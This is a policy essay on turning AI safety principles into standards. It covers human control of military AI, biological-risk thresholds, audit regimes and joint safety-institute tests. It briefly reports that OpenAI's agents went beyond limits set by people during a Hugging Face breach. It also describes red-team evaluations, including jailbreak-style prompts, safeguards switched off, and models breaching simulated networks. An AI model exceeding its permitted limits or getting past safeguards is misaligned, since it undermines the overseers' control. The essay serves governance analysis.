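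UNESCO's members could unanimously reject mass surveillance because the Recommendation neither defines the term nor provides any penalty, so their agreement does not show that they would accept a binding rule. A similar promise led to a public dispute when it was contractually binding. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused.

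A drawback of starting with narrow bans is that the dangers easiest to prohibit may not be the largest. Amodei named two main risks, misuse and loss of control. He gave an example of a ban for misuse, but for loss of control he proposed common testing standards, which take longer to write and are easier to dispute. If governments stopped after the first few bans, they would have dealt only with the part of the problem on which they already agreed.

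### What would human control require?

Leaders who agree on little else have endorsed the principle that AI must remain under human control. It comes first in September's Call for Control, and both the American and the Chinese accounts of November's talks in Shenzhen contain a version of it. Its requirements would depend on who has to follow it and how strictly they interpret it.

The weakest version of human control requires a developer's staff to be able to switch a system off. OpenAI may well have met that requirement before the Hugging Face breach, when it chose to let the evaluation continue. A stronger version requires the system to stay within limits set by people, which OpenAI's agents clearly did not do. To comply, a developer would have to restrict what its agents can reach, require a person's approval before any irreversible step, and record who approved what. Sam Altman, OpenAI's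 chief executive, went further at the Security Council, where, Xinhua reports, he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. That would make human control a condition for starting work.

An army has to decide at what stage a human should be involved. A person could approve every strike, supervise a weapon and stop it if necessary, or only set the area and type of target in advance. Requiring approval for every shot would rule out some existing defences, such as ship guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew would be too slow. Approval can also become a formality. An officer with ten seconds to check each target on a long list may have no real chance to find a mistake.

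Neither of the two largest military powers has ruled out all weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2022 paper for UN weapons talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having several features, including that they cannot be stopped once started. A weapon that could be switched off would fall outside that description, even if it chose its own targets.

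A regulator would need to turn the principle into duties it can inspect. The EU's AI Act has one of the more detailed versions, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A regulator could also ask how often human reviewers overrule a system. If they never do, either the system is very reliable or the reviewers have stopped checking. The regulator would need the case records to find out which. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its definition doesn't help with the army's problem.

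### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, where they could discuss such details, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen two months later, on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently.

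Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report attributes no remark on AI to Trump and does not connect human control with military use.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account a day later, and it covers only military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the principle from the same interview. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). In the same sentence he narrowed this to a rule that AI should not be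 autonomous for "major military actions". Later he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The differences would matter in practice. Suppose a commander orders a drone operation at dawn and AI software selects the targets for the rest of the day. The operation would satisfy Bessent's last version because a human launched it, but it could easily violate his first because nobody took part in the later decisions. Under Xi's wording, compliance might depend on whether the commander could still call the drones back. It is also unclear whether a small cyberattack by an AI agent would be covered, since nobody has explained which operations count as major. Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which is a lower standard than control.

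The accounts also differ on civilian AI. Xi's statement is broad enough to cover the companies that build frontier models. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Researchers usually reserve that word for systems far more capable than people, but Bessent used it for AI in general. Depending on the definition, a rule about superintelligence could cover today's targeting software or no existing system.

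More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The 2024 statement at least named the decision it covered. To make the Shenzhen understanding equally specific, the two governments would have to write down which military actions count as major, when a person must decide, and what that person must be able to know and stop.

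## How does a principle become a standard safety protocol?

Almost every government would accept the principle that AI must not help anyone make a biological weapon. Before a developer can apply it to a new model, somebody has to settle seven things:

1. *A threat model*, which describes who might misuse the model, and how.
2. *A capability threshold*, which says how much help is too much.
3. *An evaluation*, to find out whether the model gives that much help.
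4. *Safeguards* for a model that does, or might.
5. *A decision* to release the model or hold it back.
6. *Disclosure* of the results to the people who need them.
7. *A review* after release, because users, tools and attackers change.

Existing laws, codes and pledges require developers to take many of these steps, but let each company choose its own threshold. Two careful companies can therefore follow the same rules and reach opposite decisions. Suppose a Canadian developer and a South Korean one finish training very similar models in the same month.

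### Who might misuse the model, and how much help is too much?

The Canadian company worries about a student acting alone, and the Korean company worries about a hostile government's laboratory. A student may lack practical skills that professionals take for granted, while the laboratory has those skills but might want help designing something new. If the companies test for different dangers, they can disagree about whether their models are safe even if both are honest and competent. A common protocol would have to list the attackers that every developer must consider, and the training, money and time each attacker is assumed to have.

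A standard protocol would also need a common baseline for what a person could do without the model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook adds almost nothing to the danger. But if the baseline includes other companies' chatbots, it rises with every release, and each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. OpenAI avoided this problem in its 2025 framework by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a test that becomes easier to pass once a rival offers similar help.

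The thresholds also differ. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers and listed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Companies revise these documents often. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic and OpenAI both set their thresholds at significant help for people with only basic technical training, while Google DeepMind's referred to the additional harm expected from such help. xAI relied partly on how its model behaved, and wanted it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. A very knowledgeable model that refuses nearly all such questions could pass xAI's test and still cross OpenAI's threshold.

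The two developers would need a number to apply a phrase such as "significant help" in the same way, and the right number depends on facts that nobody knows well. Suppose that 20 people a year try to make a weapon, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success without AI, and that a model doubles that chance. The model then adds 0.02 successful attempts a year, or one every 50 years. If 2,000 people try, it adds two a year. Real attempts are too rare to show which assumption is closer to the truth, so the Canadian company could consider a doubling tolerable while the Korean company considered it a disaster.

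Lawmakers have instead put numbers on the harm. Illinois, whose governor signed an AI safety law in July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the definition covers only certain kinds of behaviour, including expert-level assistance with a biological weapon. New York set its casualty threshold at 100 people. Developers can't work out from either state's figures what test result would be too high.

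### What can an evaluation show?

The cheapest biology evaluations are sets of written questions. Developers also hire experts to look for dangerous answers, and occasionally someone runs a trial to test whether people do better with a model than without one. The Canadian and Korean companies would have to test under the same condition, with refusals either on or off, for their results to match. A model that refuses dangerous questions will look harmless when tested with refusals on, even if a determined user could get around them. The companies would also have to agree on which tools the model may use, how hard the testers must try, and what result counts as a failure, preferably before anyone sees the scores.

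*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that is the largest public test of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions.

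Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant effect. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single model.

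The trial does not show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a standard had set its threshold at a doubling of success, even this trial could not have shown whether the models were above or below it.

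The result has other limits. A real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do. But the trial did not measure how much AI would help someone with more training, and newer models are more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Developers have often been more cautious about their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. That July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. According to its September 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a release, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached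 the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns known kinds of weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, which concerns new kinds.

The trial and the precautions are compatible because Hong and colleagues looked for evidence that the models helped, while Anthropic wanted evidence that Claude Opus 4 didn't. If the result is inconclusive, the first approach leads to release without extra safeguards and the second leads to precautions. A protocol therefore has to specify what a developer must do when the evidence is unclear, which for dangerous biology may be most of the time. Precaution seems the better default here, since a company can loosen unnecessary filters later but cannot undo an epidemic. However, filters also block some legitimate medical research.

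### Safeguards and the decision to release

A developer whose model has reached the threshold can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter questions and answers, or limit some abilities to biologists whose identity it has checked. It also has to protect the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the filters. The two companies could adopt all of these measures and still provide very different levels of protection. A filter that stops a curious teenager might not stop a chemist who spends a weekend trying to get past it. To allow comparison, a standard could specify how many hours skilled testers spend trying to defeat the safeguards, and how much useful help they may obtain before the safeguards count as having failed.

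How a company releases its model also matters. If the Canadian developer keeps its model on its own servers and the Korean one publishes the weights, filters may be enough for the first model, but users of the second can run it without them, so the same test result should lead to different decisions. METR has published a template for company frameworks that divides each risk into tiers according to a model's capabilities and describes the measures for each tier. Two companies could adopt the template and still set the tiers at different capability levels.

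A protocol should then name the person or committee responsible for the decision. It should also specify whether the head of the company can overrule a finding that the model is too dangerous, and whether a competitor's behaviour can affect the decision. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes some sense for one company, because its restraint prevents less harm once similar help is available elsewhere. But if the Canadian and Korean developers both had such a clause, whichever was less careful could lower the requirements for both.

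### Disclosure and review after release

Both developers should disclose which version they tested, the threshold, the result, and how confident they are in it. If the Korean company published only a statement that its model was "safe for release", the Canadian company could not tell whether the two had reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. They should not publish everything, since a list of the dangerous questions a model answers best would help people who want to misuse it. Detailed results could go to a government evaluator while the public gets a summary.

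A model can also become more dangerous after its release, for example when someone discovers a way around its filters or connects it to new laboratory software. With an agreed list of such events, both companies would know when to test again. If a hosted model then gets a bad result, its company can strengthen the filters or withdraw the model. The publisher of a downloadable model can only warn people and fix the next version, so it has more reason to leave a wide safety margin before the first release.

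### What the existing instruments prescribe

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit already contained much of this sequence. Each company's safety framework had to identify severe risks, set the thresholds at which they would become intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. In the strongest promise, reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, companies said they would not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). At the close of the summit, the UK government announced that 27 countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 still contained no shared thresholds.

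The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of these instruments. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, and signatories must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, a company must identify the model's risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process.

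The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leaves many decisions to the company. In its framework, the company must set tiered criteria for acceptable risk, justify them and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which could give regulators some warning. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users gain access. It reports to the EU's AI Office, but the Code sets no common numerical limit on how much biological help a model may give.

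Companies do not have to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, gain access to models or order a recall.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is much more general. It specifies a management system for any organisation that develops or uses AI, from a frontier laboratory to a hospital with a chatbot. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify that it does so, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that a company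 is well organised, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested a particular model for dangerous biological capabilities, because the standard contains no capability thresholds.

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company must have four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Internal controls monitor models for risks, including to biosecurity, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives all the reports. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,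 2026). Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The companies agreed that by 31 December each would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

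Illinois has made the audit a legal duty. From 1 January 2028, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must understand frontier AI safety, and the report must explain any failure to comply with the law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, which, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, has to cover risks from models the company uses internally. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is not much for companies of this size.

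| Instrument | Legal force | Who decides how much biological help is too much? | Who checks from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Each company | Nobody is required to |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Each company, with a justification | The EU's AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Nobody, unless the organisation chooses to | A certification auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate |
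| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not specified | An auditor or evaluator hired by the company |
| Illinois law | Binding | Each company, for harms that the law defines | An auditor hired by the company, from 2028 |

### Rules about outcomes and rules about process

An outcome rule limits the danger itself. For example, it might forbid the release of any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. A process rule requires a company to take certain steps, such as running a test, recording the result and showing it to the board. Most of the duties in these five instruments concern process. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with unmitigated risks is closer to an outcome rule. So is the EU Code's fourth commitment, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, which requires a company to decide whether to proceed based on whether the risks are acceptable. But in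 both cases the company defines the outcome it must achieve.

Process rules are popular because they are easy to check and can apply before anyone agrees on a threshold. An auditor can quickly find out whether a committee met, whereas Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 people to produce an uncertain estimate of how much the models helped. But a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. By the end of January, all six companies in the White House Accord could have their teams, auditors and internal standards in place without anyone having said how much biological help is too much. Similarly, a company could pass the Illinois audit by faithfully following a lenient framework, though the framework will be public, so critics will be able to see how lenient it is.

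### Would early standards freeze bad methods?

Some experts think it is too early for detailed standards. In comments on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the most important requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist, including evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits. If regulators made today's written biology tests compulsory, developers might spend years improving their scores on questions that poorly measure what people can do in a laboratory.

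Standards can also favour large firms. OpenAI can pay for an eight-week laboratory trial more easily than a start-up can, and established companies have the staff to help write the rules. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller American laboratories were unhappy about an unpublished government framework for reviewing models before launch. The framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, and companies working with them were unsure whether they could submit theirs. Some observers thought the exclusion might help firms trying to catch up by leaving them with fewer obstacles.

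The EU Code gives small companies some relief, including simpler ways to comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter also assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to follow that chapter. They warned that the law's measure of size, the amount of computing used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

A better answer to both objections is to standardise the claim a developer must support and leave the method open. In the biological example, the claim might be that a person with basic training and eight weeks in a laboratory does no better with the released model than with the internet alone, within a stated margin. One company could support this with a trial. Another could show that it had removed the relevant material from the training data and that experts had failed to get dangerous help from the model.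 A small company could perhaps show that its model was weaker than one that had already passed. The EU Code allows this approach because it recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety.

Letting developers choose their own test methods would make an assessor's work harder. The assessor would have to judge whether a trial in Canada and a set of expert tests in South Korea support the same claim equally well, and a company may choose whichever method makes its model look best. A standard could limit this selective testing by requiring developers to report every relevant test they ran, including those with bad results, and to state in advance what result would disprove the claim.

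The methods would still need frequent revision. Under its drafters' proposal, the EU's safety chapter would be reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. That may be often enough for the claim, but probably not for the tests. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and by then the developers had released newer models.

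## Who would write the standards, and do test results carry across borders?

International standards bodies have enough members to write rules that most countries would accept, but they usually take about three years. Government AI safety institutes can develop tests much faster, but their main network has only ten members, not including China. The institutes' joint tests suggest that one country can use another's results as evidence but should not rely on the scores alone, because two competent laboratories can get very different scores from the same test.

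### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, produced ISO/IEC 42001. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers, and had published 31 standards, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). A new standard normally goes through six stages.

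1. *Proposal.* The committee votes on whether to start, usually over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and four or five must promise experts.
2. *Drafting.* A working group of experts writes the text, which can take a year or more.
3. *Committee review.* Countries on the committee comment for at least eight weeks, and the experts revise the draft until they have settled the main objections.
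4. *Enquiry.* After about eight weeks for translation, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment.
5. *Final vote.* National bodies have eight weeks to accept or reject the finished text. The committee can skip this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
6. *Publication.* This usually follows within weeks.

The votes, comments and translation alone add up to 48 weeks, so even an undisputed draft would take most of a year. Committees work to schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months. They typically revise a standard every five years, but can start sooner.

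AI models change much faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By November, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended one. If SC 42 had approved work on a hacking test in April on a 36-month schedule, the standard would be due in 2029.

The slow procedure works better for things that do not change with every model, such as vocabulary or the way a company assigns responsibility for risks. It also gives a standard unusual authority, because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A text from SC 42 could therefore have more legal effect than a better one from a few institutes. Some organisations can move faster by submitting a finished standard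 directly to the enquiry vote.

### Europe's late standards

When the European Commission has requested a standard and cited it in the European Union's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the part of the EU's AI Act that the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards for high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025, covering subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

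CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and any draft that passed its enquiry vote could skip the final vote. At the end of October, the draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies still had no standards to follow.

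Even if these standards had arrived on time, they would not have set thresholds for frontier models. The Code of Practice serves as guidance for those models until separate standards exist. Europe's experience still shows the danger of passing a law that depends on unwritten standards, because legislators then have to choose between enforcing vague duties and delaying them.

### Three ways to involve the safety institutes

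*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write standards for frontier AI, and rates each on speed, legitimacy and expertise.

| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
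| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The *Seoul signatories* are the ten countries and the European Union that signed a declaration at the 2024 summit. They are a small group with similar values, so they could agree quickly and revise their standards often, and their AI safety institutes do their own technical research. But most members are rich, and China might reject standards it had no part in writing. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

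*The United States and China* could set a common baseline for most of the leading developers and reduce the pressure to race. Other countries would probably adopt much of what they agreed. However, they would negotiate in private, without industry, civil society or most other countries. The United States suspects China of trying to manipulate international organisations, and China might not want to negotiate in a group made up mostly of American allies, so the two might have to work alone.

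In *SC 42*, the institutes would only advise their countries' official delegations. This option would be the easiest to start because the committee already exists. It also includes countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. Most of its delegates lack deep knowledge of AI, which makes it easier for companies to dominate the work. The institutes' advice could help with that, but not with the committee's slow pace.

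The three options are compatible. The Seoul signatories could write a testing standard, use it for a year, and then submit it to SC 42 for wider approval. That seems the most practical plan for test methods, but it is less convincing for thresholds, because governments can agree on how to measure a danger and still disagree about how much of it to accept.

### The institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes already exists and could write first drafts of the standards. It launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). The founding members were institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership has not changed.

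In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names. It describes the work fairly well, since the network develops ways of measuring AI and does not set limits on it.

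China is outside the network. In February 2025, Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Some on the Chinese side also want common methods. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. Contributors to the report included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the British Standards Institution.

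The network completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. The guide builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States still influences the methods. It covers tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and trials of how much AI helps people. Those are the most useful tests for many of the gravest dangers, including biological weapons and hacking. Members plan further guidance, especially on agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

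### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, on a model from Meta in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no exercise after the third and noted that the United States did not take part in it.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average,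 and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points.

An AI model also graded every answer, and in six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human graders more than 5% of the time, reaching 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted it. A laboratory that relied on the AI grader alone would have missed many of the failures.

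Translation caused other problems. Software translating prompts into Cantonese kept mixing in Mandarin, so a native speaker had to make heavy corrections. One prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate copyright. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. This difference in law made the prompt an invalid test even though it was translated correctly.

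The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. The United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of testing two agents on 158 tasks from Singapore's part, in nine languages. This time the institutes used two AI graders as well as people. They also had to decide how much of the agents' software tools to translate, since programmers in many countries write parts of their code in English.

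Singapore ran the main tests in the multilingual exercise and in its part of the agent exercise, while most of the other institutes translated prompts and graded answers. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests, and Japan repeated the Japanese ones. France and South Korea ran variations on the agent tasks. We can therefore learn more from the exercises about languages and graders than about whether two countries testing independently would get the same result.

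Better evidence on that comes from a separate project by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). Each institute designed six routine office and customer service tasks, and both ran all 12 on test systems they had built separately. In one task, an agent had to email a meeting summary to another company without including an internal note about possibly suing it. Each institute ran every task ten times with each of three models, using the same grading criteria and the same AI grader. The table shows how often an agent both did everything correctly and handled the data safely.

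| Tasks and model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's tasks, model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's tasks, model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's tasks, model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than five points, and the models rank in the same order on both systems. But if a standard had required 50% on Singapore's tasks, model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. Nearly all of the gap between model B's two scores came from how well it did the work, since it handled the data safely in every run on Singapore's system and all but one on South Korea's.

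The two systems differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much each difference affected the results. In Singapore's system the agent and a simulated user took turns, while in South Korea's the agent had to decide when to consult the user. The institutes also used different software tools and different limits on the length of a run. In some runs the simulated users, which were also AI models, invented information that changed what the agent did.

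The network's guide lists further causes. Companies that host the same model may run it with different settings, which can change what it can do. The amount of reasoning a tester allows can have the same effect. Prompts are the hardest to standardise. A shared prompt may suit one model better than another, but if testers look for the best prompt for each model, the score partly measures the testers' skill. The network recommends consistent grading but lets the choice of prompts depend on the purpose of the test. It also asks testers to record the model version, the host, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and the full logs. The public repository of findings planned in Paris would need the same details, except sensitive ones, to be very useful for comparing results.

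### Britain checks OpenAI's rating

In autumn 2026 a government institute tested OpenAI's own judgment of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability is "Critical". The company says a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch.

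The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median usage cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute said the results supported OpenAI's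 view that both newer models had reached the Critical threshold.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company with alert staff might have stopped the attacks.

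A second outside tester, the security company Irregular, reached a less alarming conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the testers used different targets. But OpenAI's threshold depends on the word "hardened", and without a standard definition, two careful testers can disagree about whether a model has crossed that threshold.

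The British test is still an advance on a company testing its own model. The institute chose the target and published a result that OpenAI could not control. It was also an easy case politically, because the company had already given its model the worst rating. A harder case would be a model that the company rated "High" and the institute found to be "Critical". The institute is a research body that cannot block a release, and it published its findings about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

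### When could one country accept another's tests?

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results, so a company does not have to repeat the same test in every market. If South Korea's institute found that the Korean developer's new model gives no dangerous help with biology, Canada could accept that result and let the company offer the model there without repeating the test.

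Canada would first need a testing requirement, because otherwise there would be nothing for the Korean result to satisfy. The two governments would then have to agree on what the test must show and under which conditions. They would also need a way to confirm that the company is selling the version the institute tested, and a date or event after which the result expires.

Canada would also have to trust the Korean testers. In other industries, laboratories show their competence by testing identical samples and comparing the results. AI institutes could do the same with a few reference models every year, much as Singapore and South Korea did. If one institute repeatedly got much lower scores for dangerous abilities than the others, the others would know to examine its methods before accepting its results. Many countries could not take part yet. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and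 found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because Canadian officials would want the logs to check a result properly, and those might contain instructions for growing a pathogen. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute has argued for being open about a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details. Allies could exchange those details confidentially, but the United States and China probably would not, at least on hacking and weapons.

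Tests of safeguards are less portable than tests of ability. A model that refuses dangerous requests in Korean may answer them in French, so Canada would have to test the refusals in its own languages even if it accepted all other foreign test results.

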